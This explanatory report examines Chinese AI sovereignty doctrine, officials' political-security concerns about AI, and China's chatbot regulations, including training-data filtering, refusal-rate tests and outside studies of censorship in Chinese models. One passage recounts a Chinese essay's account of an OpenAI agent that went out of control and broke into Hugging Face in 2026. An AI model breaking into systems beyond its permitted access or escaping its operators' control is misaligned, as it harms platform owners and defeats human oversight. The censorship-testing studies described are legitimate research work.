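# AI sovereignty in Chinese policy: national control and international AI rules, compared with internet and outer-space governance

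## What does "AI sovereignty" mean in Chinese policy?

AI sovereignty is the claim that each state has the right to regulate, develop and choose artificial intelligence within its borders as it sees fit. Chinese legal scholars defined the term (人工智能主权) in 2020. Chinese diplomats defend most of the claim, though they usually use other words. The idea grew out of cyber sovereignty, an older Chinese principle that a state has jurisdiction over the networks, data and online activity on its territory.

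Governments exercise sovereignty when they sign treaties as well as when they control technology at home. China's frequent appeals to sovereignty therefore seem to support, but can't prove, the common claim that it prefers national control of technology to international agreement. China has drafted a treaty on weapons in outer space, and in July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental AI organization in Shanghai. A fair test of the claim has to start with the rights that Chinese officials assert.

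### What the word sovereignty covers

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI the four senses of sovereignty distinguished by the political scientist Stephen Krasner. Domestic sovereignty is a government's effective authority inside its own territory, such as a regulator's ability to make a company withdraw a chatbot. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace settlement of 1648, is the exclusion of outsiders from that authority. International legal sovereignty is states' recognition of one another, and is linked to the UN Charter's principle that large and small states are legally equal. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, whether goods, people, money or information. A state can have one kind of sovereignty without another. For example, a small country may have full legal equality at the UN but almost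 no control over the data its citizens send to foreign servers.

Chinese official texts draw on all four, though not evenly. The fullest official statement is the Chinese government's *中方关于网络主权的立场*, a position paper on cyber sovereignty for a UN working group. In it Beijing defines cyber sovereignty as supreme authority at home and independence abroad, and then divides it into four rights:

- Independence: a state chooses its own path of network development, its governance model and its public policies, without outside interference.
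- Equality: it takes part in international rule-making on the same footing as other states.
- Jurisdiction: it makes laws, administers them and judges cases about the facilities, people, conduct and data on its territory.
- Defence: it builds up its own cyber security and protects its legitimate interests within the limits of the UN Charter.

Control over cross-border data flows falls under jurisdiction rather than a separate heading, since data is among the things a state may regulate. China also claims "necessary and reasonable" jurisdiction over particular online conduct abroad that has a genuine and sufficient link to the country. Many large states make similar claims, but the claim is in tension with a rule against any outside interference.

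### From cyber sovereignty to digital sovereignty

China Brief's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future*, a 2024 study from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, traces the idea of cyber sovereignty to the period between 1994 and 2005, when Chinese academics began to debate cyberspace, sovereignty and "digital colonialism". The government took up the idea in a 2010 white paper on the internet, and in 2015 Xi Jinping spoke of each country's right to "independently choose" its path of cyber development, model of regulation and internet policies.

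That formula has hardly changed since. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported the same three items from a later government white paper on cyberspace. The Chinese government's *中国关于全球数字治理有关问题的立场*, a submission to the UN on digital governance, asked for respect for cyber sovereignty and for each country's choice of its "digital development path". The English version, *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023), dates from May 2023. In July 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) used much the same wording, but called for respect for "digital sovereignty" and extended the free choice to AI technologies, products and services. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper* (2026), ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called digital sovereignty "another important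 principle after cyber sovereignty", so the new term adds to the old one rather than replacing it.

Data sovereignty developed alongside these, and Chinese scholars are less sure of it. Tang Zheng, a professor of international law at Wuhan University, describes it as the state's authority to govern intangible data through legislation, administration and the courts. In *数据主权的博弈与理论重构*, Tang concedes that the theory is immature. Companies copy data, split it up and store the pieces in several countries, so a state could base its claim on where the data is stored, where someone acted, where the effects occurred or who controls the data. Tang finds limits in each of these rules.

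"Digital sovereignty" was a European term before it was an official Chinese one. The European Union defined it as Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world. A country may lack that ability, but Beijing presents digital sovereignty as a right that every state already has and others need only respect.

### AI sovereignty and sovereign AI

The legal scholars Zhao Jun and Li Wanzhen defined AI sovereignty in 2020. *数字经济背景下的人工智能国际法规制* (Shen Wei and Zhao Erya, 2022) restates their definition in two parts. Domestically, a state has legislative, judicial and administrative jurisdiction over AI technology and AI entities. Internationally, it has the right to plan and protect its own AI industry without interference from other states. China Brief's summary of the definition includes only the domestic part. The international part also matters because it extends to industrial policy,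 and a government could use it to object to foreign export controls on chips.

Shen and Zhao, international law scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, then broaden the concept into three layers. At the application layer, a state regulates the people who use AI, in settings from shopping platforms to automated weapons. The data layer, which includes training data, is the same as data sovereignty. At the algorithm layer, the state demands transparency and regulates developers.

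Shen and Zhao use the concept of AI sovereignty to weaken national borders, in the sovereignty sense, so that lawyers have a theoretical basis for international rules. They see a basic conflict between exclusive state authority and data that naturally flows across borders, and they worry about a fragmented digital world. One of the main Chinese texts on AI sovereignty is therefore an argument for more international law, so using the phrase does not always mean rejecting international agreement.

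Chinese scholars have not settled on the phrase either. In *人工智能治理中的技术自主权*, Zhao Jingwu (2025), a law professor at Beihang University in Beijing, asks whether cyber sovereignty extends to AI governance and instead proposes a "right of technological autonomy". Under this right, a state manages its own technology, chooses whom to cooperate with and may take reciprocal countermeasures. The inclusion of countermeasures goes further than Zhao Jun and Li's definition.

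Writers often confuse AI sovereignty with "sovereign AI" (主权人工智能). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, described sovereign AI at a summit in Dubai in February 2024 as a country's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. In *"主权人工智能"在"全球南方"的兴起及中国的合作应对*, Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026) treat AI sovereignty as a legal concept, concerning whether a state is *entitled* to govern AI, and sovereign AI as a matter of policy, concerning what the state is *able* to do. On their account, a country makes its AI sovereignty real by building sovereign AI.

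Zhang and Chen, both at Fudan University in Shanghai, also point out that Nvidia had a commercial interest because it sells chips. Yew and colleagues similarly worry that the market for "sovereign" clouds, data centres and language models lets vendors decide what sovereignty means.

China Brief concludes that China has attained cyber sovereignty but lacks the technology for "AI sovereignty". In Zhang and Chen's terms, this conclusion concerns sovereign AI and doesn't address the legal claim. Their own aim for capability is modest, since they want control over AI within an open world economy and don't think a state needs to own every part of the supply chain. They also admit that China is still some way from replacing foreign high-end chips for training large models.

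### Who speaks for China, and in which words

Scholars' definitions bind nobody, so it matters which Chinese institution has used which words.

Xi's speeches carry the most weight. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, spoke at a UN-attended meeting in Xi'an. *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026) takes all four of its main headings word for word from Xi's Shanghai address the month before. The Foreign Ministry presents China's positions to other governments. A position paper it submits to a UN body is about as formal as a statement gets short of a treaty text, while a spokesperson's answer to a reporter mostly repeats agreed language.

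The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and writes rules that AI companies in the country must obey. The Commerce Ministry runs trade policy and export controls, so its notices affect which technology may leave China. The State Council Information Office publishes the government's white papers, which explain and persuade but create no legal duties. For example, the government says its June 2026 white paper on global governance is meant to introduce China's principles and foster "broader consensus".

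Scholars can be closer to policy than their titles suggest. A group of universities and research institutes led by Wuhan University published *网络主权*, a text on the theory and practice of cyber sovereignty, and revised it several times. The third version, *网络主权* (2021), appeared in September 2021. CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, a page from a NATO-accredited research centre, dates an official Chinese paper on sovereignty in cyberspace to that December. The scholars' sentence on the right of independence is nearly identical to the government's. It isn't certain who borrowed from whom, since officials may well have contributed to the scholars' text.

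China Brief found in 2024 that policy documents did not use the term "AI sovereignty". The only direct reference it found from a Party member came from a delegate to China's political advisory body, who was borrowing Huang's "sovereign AI". Yet the same study reports that officials of the Cyberspace Administration and the Foreign Ministry had publicly affirmed AI sovereignty. The two findings are consistent if the officials endorsed the idea without using the term, as speakers in the study's other examples seem to have done. In 2023, for example, China's UN ambassador called for AI governance systems that suit each country's "national conditions".

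Official wording has varied since then, but the main texts still don't use the label "AI sovereignty". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative), issued in October 2023, says that AI suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty, obey their laws and accept their jurisdiction. China sent the Initiative to a UN commission again in November 2025, as *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025). In *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), Ma used "sovereign equality" instead and spoke of equal participation, decision-making and benefits. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, asked that AI not erode the diversity of civilizations and did not use the word "sovereignty". A month later, Sun asked that AI respect "the sovereignty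 and cultural diversity of all countries".

The exact phrase "AI sovereignty" appears in headlines. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), a Global Times article, used it for a document in which the Foreign Ministry had written "digital sovereignty". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an American commentator's column on Xi's speech, had a headline about China promoting "AI sovereignty". The term fairly describes a position that Chinese officials hold, but it is mostly used by others.

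### Kinds of international rule

A binding treaty creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it. A voluntary norm, which lawyers often call soft law, is a standard of conduct that states endorse without legal obligation. When Shen and Zhao surveyed the field in 2022, they found no multilateral treaty devoted to AI but plenty of soft law, such as the 2019 principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Even where a binding trade agreement covered AI, the parties promised only to "endeavor" to promote ethical frameworks, which Shen and Zhao read as closer to a declaration than a commitment.

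Three years later, Shen and Chen (2025), in *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动*, described a similar mix of voluntary initiatives and some binding regional law. They want China to promote both non-binding and binding international rules, and to write domestic rules quickly so that these influence international law. On this view, national regulation is a route to international agreement, though it would favour whoever regulates first.

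Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, with methods ranging from data exchange to on-site inspection. It is the part of a treaty that intrudes most on sovereignty in the Westphalian sense, because foreign inspectors need access to places and records that a government regards as its own. A state can accept a binding commitment and still refuse inspections, so its attitudes to treaties and to verification need separate evidence.

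Rules also differ in who writes them. In multilateral governance, states write the rules, usually through the United Nations, while in multistakeholder governance companies, engineers and civil groups also take part. Hung (2025), in *Exploring China's cyber sovereignty concept and artificial intelligence governance model*, finds that scholars disagree about China's position. Some think it rejects the multistakeholder model outright, others think it wants states to lead but accepts non-state participants, and a third group sees no settled Chinese view. Hung statistically analysed recurring themes in official and state-affiliated texts and concluded that China is carrying a state-centred view of international order from the internet into AI. That method can't show how much say Beijing would give a company or a university in practice. But the 2023 Initiative and the 2026 position paper both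 favour the second view. The Initiative welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organizations and individual citizens into AI governance, and the position paper pairs "participation of all stakeholders" with a "leading role" for government.

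## Why do Chinese officials see AI as a risk to political control?

In Chinese doctrine, political security means protecting Communist Party rule and the socialist system. Officials fear that AI could weaken it by exposing the public to text and images the Party has not approved, and by making China dependent on technology that other countries control. They also fear falling behind in AI, which limits how strictly they are willing to regulate it.

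### Political security and the 2025 white paper

The doctrine dates from April 2014, when Xi Jinping proposed a "holistic approach to national security" at the first full meeting of a new Party commission. Under this approach, security covers much more than armies and spies. *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (Goto, 2025), a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, lists 20 fields, including food, finance and the deep sea. Politics is first and AI is eighteenth.

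AI entered the doctrine gradually. In October 2018 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". In November 2021 the Politburo said the state had to govern AI security better, alongside biological, cyber and data security. In 2024 a Party plenum called for a system to regulate AI safety. *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), an essay in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, recounts all three steps. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a call for AI *anquan* can cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice as well as one that criticises the Party.

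In May 2025 the government published its first white paper on national security as a whole, *China's National Security in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). It describes China's approach as "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security". An English summary in China Daily (2025) translates the second part as "political security as the fundamental task". The wording makes the people's safety the goal and Party rule the foundation. Alexis von Sydow's *Sources of instability* (2025), a commentary from the Swedish National China Centre, concludes that the Party's survival ranks above everything else, because the government presents any loss of Party control as a path to national disintegration, a premise under which the people's safety and the Party's can't conflict.

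On ideology, the government bluntly accuses "anti-China forces in the West" of using infiltration and sabotage to promote Westernization and division, and it insists that Party leadership and the socialist system must "remain intact". Goto summarizes China's first task as protecting its system of rule, institutions and ideology from hostile forces.

The wording on AI is much vaguer. AI appears with quantum technology and biotechnology as a source of "unpredictable risks and challenges" to national security and social stability around the world. It also appears with cyberspace and data among the new domains that China should use and secure. Neither Goto nor von Sydow finds an account of how AI would endanger Party rule.

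Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, whose ministry handles foreign intelligence and counter-espionage, gave a fuller account in September 2026. His article in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine described six risks from AI and put political security first. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, called the article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses AI's dangers.

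### Chatbots that give unplanned answers

Most internet censorship deals with text that already exists, by deleting posts, blocking websites or filtering keywords. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so its developer can't read all the answers in advance.

Censoring the training data only partly solves the problem. In a 2023 remark quoted by Democracy Digest, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, said that even a model trained only on a censored set of books can combine them in ways that produce flawed or politically sensitive information. For example, it might compare figures in two approved economic histories and conclude that one period of Party rule went badly, even if neither book says so. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, added that chatbots also produce false information, which is a problem for a party that wants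 to manage what people say online.

In a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, Woo (2025) wrote that chatbots are a particular problem for Beijing because their answers could lead people to question Party rule. Woo infers this fear from regulations and recent purges of online content. Woo also reports that in November 2025 Beijing formalized rules under which companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data and chatbots must pass an ideological test before release.

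Those rules are better evidence of the fear than anything officials say. A government that trusted chatbots to give politically acceptable answers would have little reason to test their ideology. Chen's article doesn't mention this problem, and the political risk it describes comes from people who misuse AI. That may only be because a security minister's job is to deal with enemies. It would also be awkward for a minister to suggest in public that Chinese companies' products might turn their users against the Party.

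### Synthetic content in large quantities

Chen, a Chinese official, writes that hostile forces use deepfake audio and video, AI-generated text and images, and automated versions of "water armies" (a Chinese term for crowds of paid commenters) to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Chen calls this public-opinion warfare and cognitive warfare, and says it directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security.

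The important change is that software could write thousands of different, plausible comments at almost no cost. A state can identify a group of human commenters because they are few or because they repeat one another. With such software in use, censors would have more to read and fewer patterns to look for. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), a partial translation of Chen's article with an introduction, describes this worry about persuasive, varied and apparently human text on an industrial scale.

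Chen reports that China had more than 500 million users of AI products by June 2026, and that they and their software used more than 140 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, far more than anyone reads, so much of this use is presumably automated work. The figures show that AI is widely used in China, but not how much political material people see. Chen's account of this risk names no specific rumour or campaign.

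Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities removed nearly one million pieces of AI-generated content in about three months. They had judged this content illegal or harmful, but it was not necessarily political. The figure counts only what censors caught, so it doesn't show whether synthetic content spreads faster than they can act.

### Foreign models and foreign values

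A foreign government could deliberately use AI to influence Chinese opinion. A foreign model could also unintentionally carry the values of the society that made it, because it learned from that society's writing and its developers chose how it should answer. Official texts are much clearer about deliberate influence than about the unintended kind.

In the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the Chinese government opposes using technological advantages in AI to manipulate opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". In China, "social system" refers to socialism under the Party. The clause extends the white paper's complaint about Western infiltration to AI. Xi's request in July 2026 that AI not erode the diversity of civilizations is closer to the idea of inherited values, but it is general and doesn't mention Party rule.

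The stronger claim, that a Western chatbot is politically dangerous simply because it answers freely, comes mainly from journalists. Michael Schuman argued in The Atlantic in 2023 that ChatGPT threatens a system built on controlling information. Semafor reports that China blocks Western chatbots, which is consistent with the claim. But officials can also cite espionage as a reason for keeping foreign models out. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), an English account of Chen's article, objects to foreign AI products because careless Chinese users enter sensitive information into them and so send it abroad. This implies that some people in China still use these products despite the block.

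### Dependence on foreign chips and models

Chen's fourth risk is technological monopoly. According to Chen, countries that lead in AI theory, model design and computing power invoke national security to put companies on trade blacklists, restrict technology, dominate industry standards and build closed-source ecosystems. Chen doesn't name the countries, though the description fits the United States best.

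The government is franker in the Chinese text of the white paper, where it concedes that other countries still have a hold over some of China's key core technologies. The English text in the Foreign Languages Press's bilingual edition omits this clause and an admission that the economic recovery is not yet secure, and goes straight to natural disasters and workplace accidents.

Xi calls for self-reliance to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that Xi told a Politburo session in April 2025 to use the state's ability to mobilize resources nationwide for AI. Chen had already called for greater technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions in a 2024 article, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*. The 2026 article includes a call for more research into computing chips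 and software.

Of these mechanisms, foreign governments withholding chips has the weakest connection to political control. It can slow Chinese industry, but that doesn't by itself change what anyone thinks of the Party, and Chen treats this as a problem of unbalanced development. Any effect on political control would have to come through slower economic growth. Von Sydow reads the white paper as treating a failure to develop as a threat to national survival, and detects a worry that stagnation and public dissatisfaction could undermine the Party's legitimacy. The worry about legitimacy is an outside analyst's inference, though a plausible one.

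The government's position also appears inconsistent, because it objects in the white paper to "overstretching the concept of national security" while its own concept covers 20 fields. A Chinese official could reply that a state may define its security as broadly as it likes at home, and that the objection is to using security as a pretext for restricting others. This reply is less convincing because, as Goto observes, China enforces some of its own security laws beyond its borders.

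### Control and competitiveness

In 2023 Sheehan said that generative AI had brought two of the Party's main aims, controlling information and leading in AI, into conflict. Strict rules on what a chatbot may say take up developers' time, leave them with less data and may make the product worse, while looser rules let more unapproved answers through.

Officials seem to disagree about how heavily to regulate AI. According to Semafor's summary of the Wall Street Journal report, some hesitate to regulate heavily because they fear condemning China to "second-tier status" behind the United States. This evidence is journalistic and doesn't show how many officials hold that view or how senior they are.

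The balance between control and growth has also shifted over time, and an account by analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that it depends partly on how far behind China's leaders feel. In their account, China prioritized economic stimulus for a period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which put Chinese models at the global frontier. China's leaders seemed surprised and responded with new confidence. They invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster, while also promising more AI law.

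No senior official argues in public that China should sacrifice AI development for control. In November 2025, Wu Dong, the Cyberspace Administration's chief engineer, called AI an "irreversible trend" and said that China would keep prioritizing its development from 2026 to 2030 (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). At the same conference, cyberspace and legal officials asked for legal "red lines" to keep AI controllable, according to China Daily's report from Wuzhen (2025). In June 2026, the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, published *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, whose title roughly means "escorting high-quality AI development with high-level security".

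Even Chen takes this position. In Cowhig's translation, the minister calls AI a strategic industry and describes innovation as the main driving force, with security as the "baseline requirement". *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that Beijing dismissed American appeals for a slower pace at about the time the article appeared. Business Standard noted that Chen didn't address those appeals, though he had an obvious opportunity to call for a slowdown on political grounds if he wanted one.

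The state also wants to use AI to maintain control. According to Cowhig's summary, "AI Plus", a 2025 national strategy for spreading AI through the economy and government, includes law enforcement, public safety and cyberspace governance. AI can help censors find forbidden posts as well as help people write them, so a slowdown in AI would also hurt Beijing politically.

### Political risk compared with other risks

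Chen's six risks, in the original order, are:

| Risk | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written rumours, automated accounts |
| Cyber attack | American models that are good at finding software flaws, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Espionage and leaks | AI-assisted data collection by foreign agencies; Chinese users of foreign AI products |
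| Technological monopoly | Trade blacklists, technology controls, closed-source ecosystems |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
| Warfare | Intelligence and targeting in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

The security minister lists political risk first, but this is weak evidence of how much officials worry about AI in particular, because Chinese security doctrine always ranks political security highest. The sources of danger are more informative. Five of the six risks involve an adversary or a rival, and only the social governance risk is mainly about the technology itself going wrong.

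Misuse is thus central to Chen's list, and political risk is largely one form of it. Chen does not separately list loss of human control, meaning an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who run it. The closest item is a warning that "Lobster" and similar open-source AI agents, which became popular in early 2026, could let outsiders take over a user's device remotely, which would give control to another person rather than to the AI.

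Xi has been more direct about loss of control. Shortly before visiting a Beijing technology park in February 2026, he told the Politburo to prepare for "new types of risk", naming technology getting out of control, ethical failures and the abuse of data. The Cyberspace Administration's magazine quotes this instruction in a September 2026 essay and gives a recent example. According to the essay, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI later admitted that the agent was one of its own models, out of control. The essay says that American closed models refused to help with the response and that a Chinese open-source model resolved the crisis. It treats loss of control as a serious risk, but it also presents American AI as the source of the danger and credits Chinese AI with the solution.

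Job loss is less prominent, and Chen leaves it out. Von Sydow reads a phrase in the white paper about balancing "technology and employment" as a likely reference to unemployment and the instability it causes. Zhang Xin's *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a Global Times opinion piece on the April 2025 Politburo session, lists job shocks alongside bias, privacy leaks, deepfakes and loss of control, and warns that such risks could disturb the economic and social order and even threaten national security. By this reasoning, mass unemployment would also be a political risk, though the threat to the Party would come from unemployed workers rather than from chatbot output.

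Political risk is therefore the most prominent danger in texts from the security side of the state, but it is less prominent when Xi talks about the technology itself. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi asked an international audience how people should live with thinking machines, and how to keep algorithmic decisions safe, make governance keep pace with the technology and share the benefits. Xi did not mention the Party in any of these questions. Chen puts political security first but also supports international rules. Near the end of the September article, Chen opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers" and calls for a fair and open system of international AI rules.

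## How does China control AI models at home?

China controls AI mainly by regulating the services that companies offer to the public. Before a company opens a chatbot to Chinese users, it has to filter the training data, test the model's answers and file with the Cyberspace Administration. After launch, it has to monitor what users type. Far fewer rules apply to research models that the public can't use. In October 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

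### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Chinese regulators have written separate rules for each type of AI product, and the country has no general AI law. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, reports that no official draft has appeared.

The first three sets of rules covered recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies information control as a central goal of all three. A later Carnegie study (2024) traces the first two to long-standing Party concerns about online content. It also finds that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies influenced the drafting, so the rules cover more than censorship.

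The algorithm rules took effect in March 2022 and apply to software that selects or ranks what people see, such as news feeds or products in a shopping app. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", the company must enter its algorithm in a government registry within ten working days of launch. The quoted phrase, which recurs in most later rules, roughly means that the service could spread opinions or help people organize. The rules also let users switch off personalized recommendations and require delivery platforms to protect workers' rights when algorithms assign orders.

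The deep-synthesis rules followed in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for text, images, audio and video that software generates or alters, including deepfakes. Providers must verify users' identities and label content that could mislead people. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must tell users to get the consent of the person they are imitating.

Seven government bodies then issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 and still form the core of the system. According to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025), the measures require generated content to follow "Core Socialist Values" and not disrupt economic or social order. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and an entry in the algorithm registry. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model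 and report to the authorities.

The Measures were milder than the draft of April 2023. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. The final version requires them to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempts models that are not offered to the public in mainland China. Regulators were evidently willing to give up some control to keep Chinese developers competitive.

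Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. They require a label that people can see or hear, such as a caption on a video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check the metadata of uploads and warn viewers when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. The labels help people recognize deepfakes and help the authorities trace a rumour to the service that produced it.

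A national security standard for generative AI followed in November 2025, with detailed tests for chatbots. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Their new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. According to Legal 500, the article creates no detailed duties for companies but gives later AI rules a basis in statute. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that the amendments also extended the law's reach abroad.

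The newest rules concern software that acts like a person. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao describes three regulatory developments of July 2026, on AI ethics, AI agents and "anthropomorphic" AI, as a move from broad principles to operational, risk-based requirements. Anthropomorphic services include companion chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. A December 2025 draft of the rules for these services proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use and required a human to take over if a user talked of suicide. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some major platforms suspended their human-like role-play features while they reviewed the requirements. Political control is only part of the reason for rules like these, since governments elsewhere also worry about children and lonely adults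 becoming dependent on such products.

### A new chatbot, from training data to launch

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the November 2025 standard, shows most clearly what a company has to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, published an English translation in 2026. The standard's number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but regulators use it to support filing and testing, so ignoring it would be risky for a company. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard, as did Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose own products are tested against it.

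The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. It also includes terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Apart from the first few, most of the risks would be familiar to a safety team at an American AI company.

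Suppose a company wants to launch a text chatbot that works in Chinese and English. It first checks a random sample from each data source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting anything. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It samples the data again after collection, with the same limit. An overseas news site that often criticizes the Party could be excluded entirely if political articles made up 6% of the sample, even if most of its articles were about sport or business.

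The company then filters all the remaining data using keywords, classification software and human checks. The standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk in the "core values" group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The company may use foreign data but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data; the standard gives no ratio.

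During training, the company treats the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. It can fine-tune the model on examples of good and bad answers, and a human reviewer has to approve each of these examples. Next it writes three banks of test questions:

- At least 2,000 questions that might draw out risky content, covering all 31 risks.
- At least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse.
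- At least 500 questions that it should *not* refuse, including questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

It updates all three every month and tests the model on random samples from them. The main thresholds are as follows.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy | Main text |
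| Filtered data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix |
| Filtered data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable | Main text; sample sizes in appendix |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | Appendix |
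| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | Appendix |

The appendix is "for reference", so its refusal rates have less force than the 90% pass rate. The main text requires a chatbot only to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others.

The last row of the table keeps developers from passing by making a chatbot refuse every question that mentions politics. Such a chatbot would produce no forbidden answers, but it would refuse far more than 15 of the 300 questions it was supposed to answer. The company therefore has to train the model to discuss China's political system in an acceptable way, which is harder than training it to refuse and probably more useful to the Party.

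The 90% pass rate is an average over all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs as few as 50 on separatism, so a model could fail all 50 and still pass if it did well on the rest. Officials can also test models themselves instead of relying on the company's figures. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, that officials were putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies.

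After the tests, the company files its safety assessment with the Cyberspace Administration through the agency's provincial office, along with materials such as the blocked keywords and test questions. A company that only builds an app on another company's approved model has a simpler registration. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the full filing, so approval was routine.

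Once a chatbot launches, the company scans what users type and must suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. It employs enough monitors for the size of the service. Their duties include keeping up with national policy, so the company may need to add keywords for subjects that were previously harmless. After an important update to the model, the company repeats its safety assessment. If the chatbot runs on a user's phone, it includes a keyword filter that is updated whenever the phone is online.

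It isn't clear how closely companies follow these measures. In its introduction, CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter ones, given how fiercely companies in China compete and how quickly they release new models.

### Measurements of political censorship

Researchers outside China have tested how these controls affect models' answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate.

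The Chinese models censored more than the American ones in English too. A model could pick up censorship by accident from Chinese-language training data, because China censors its internet and the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, limits what Chinese writers see and quote. English training data is much less affected, so the result suggests that developers made deliberate choices in training, although it can't fully separate those choices from the effects of filtered data.

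Promptfoo, an American company that makes software for testing AI, found a much higher rate. In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* (2025), it put 1,360 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects to DeepSeek's R1, which refused about 85% of them. Promptfoo chose these subjects because they were likely to cause refusals, while Pan and Xu asked a broader set of questions. The rate depends heavily on which questions researchers ask, so neither figure measures censorship in Chinese AI as a whole. Pan and Xu's study is better evidence that Chinese models are different because it compares them with American models, while Promptfoo's test had no comparison group.

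Refusal counts also miss some censorship, because a model can answer a question about Taiwan at length while repeating the government's position as fact. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025), found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models used for comparison. An American agency has an obvious interest in such a result, and deciding which narratives are misleading requires judgment. But the finding fits the Chinese standard, which rewards acceptable answers and penalizes excessive refusal. If developers get better at meeting that standard, refusal rates could fall while political control stays the same or grows.

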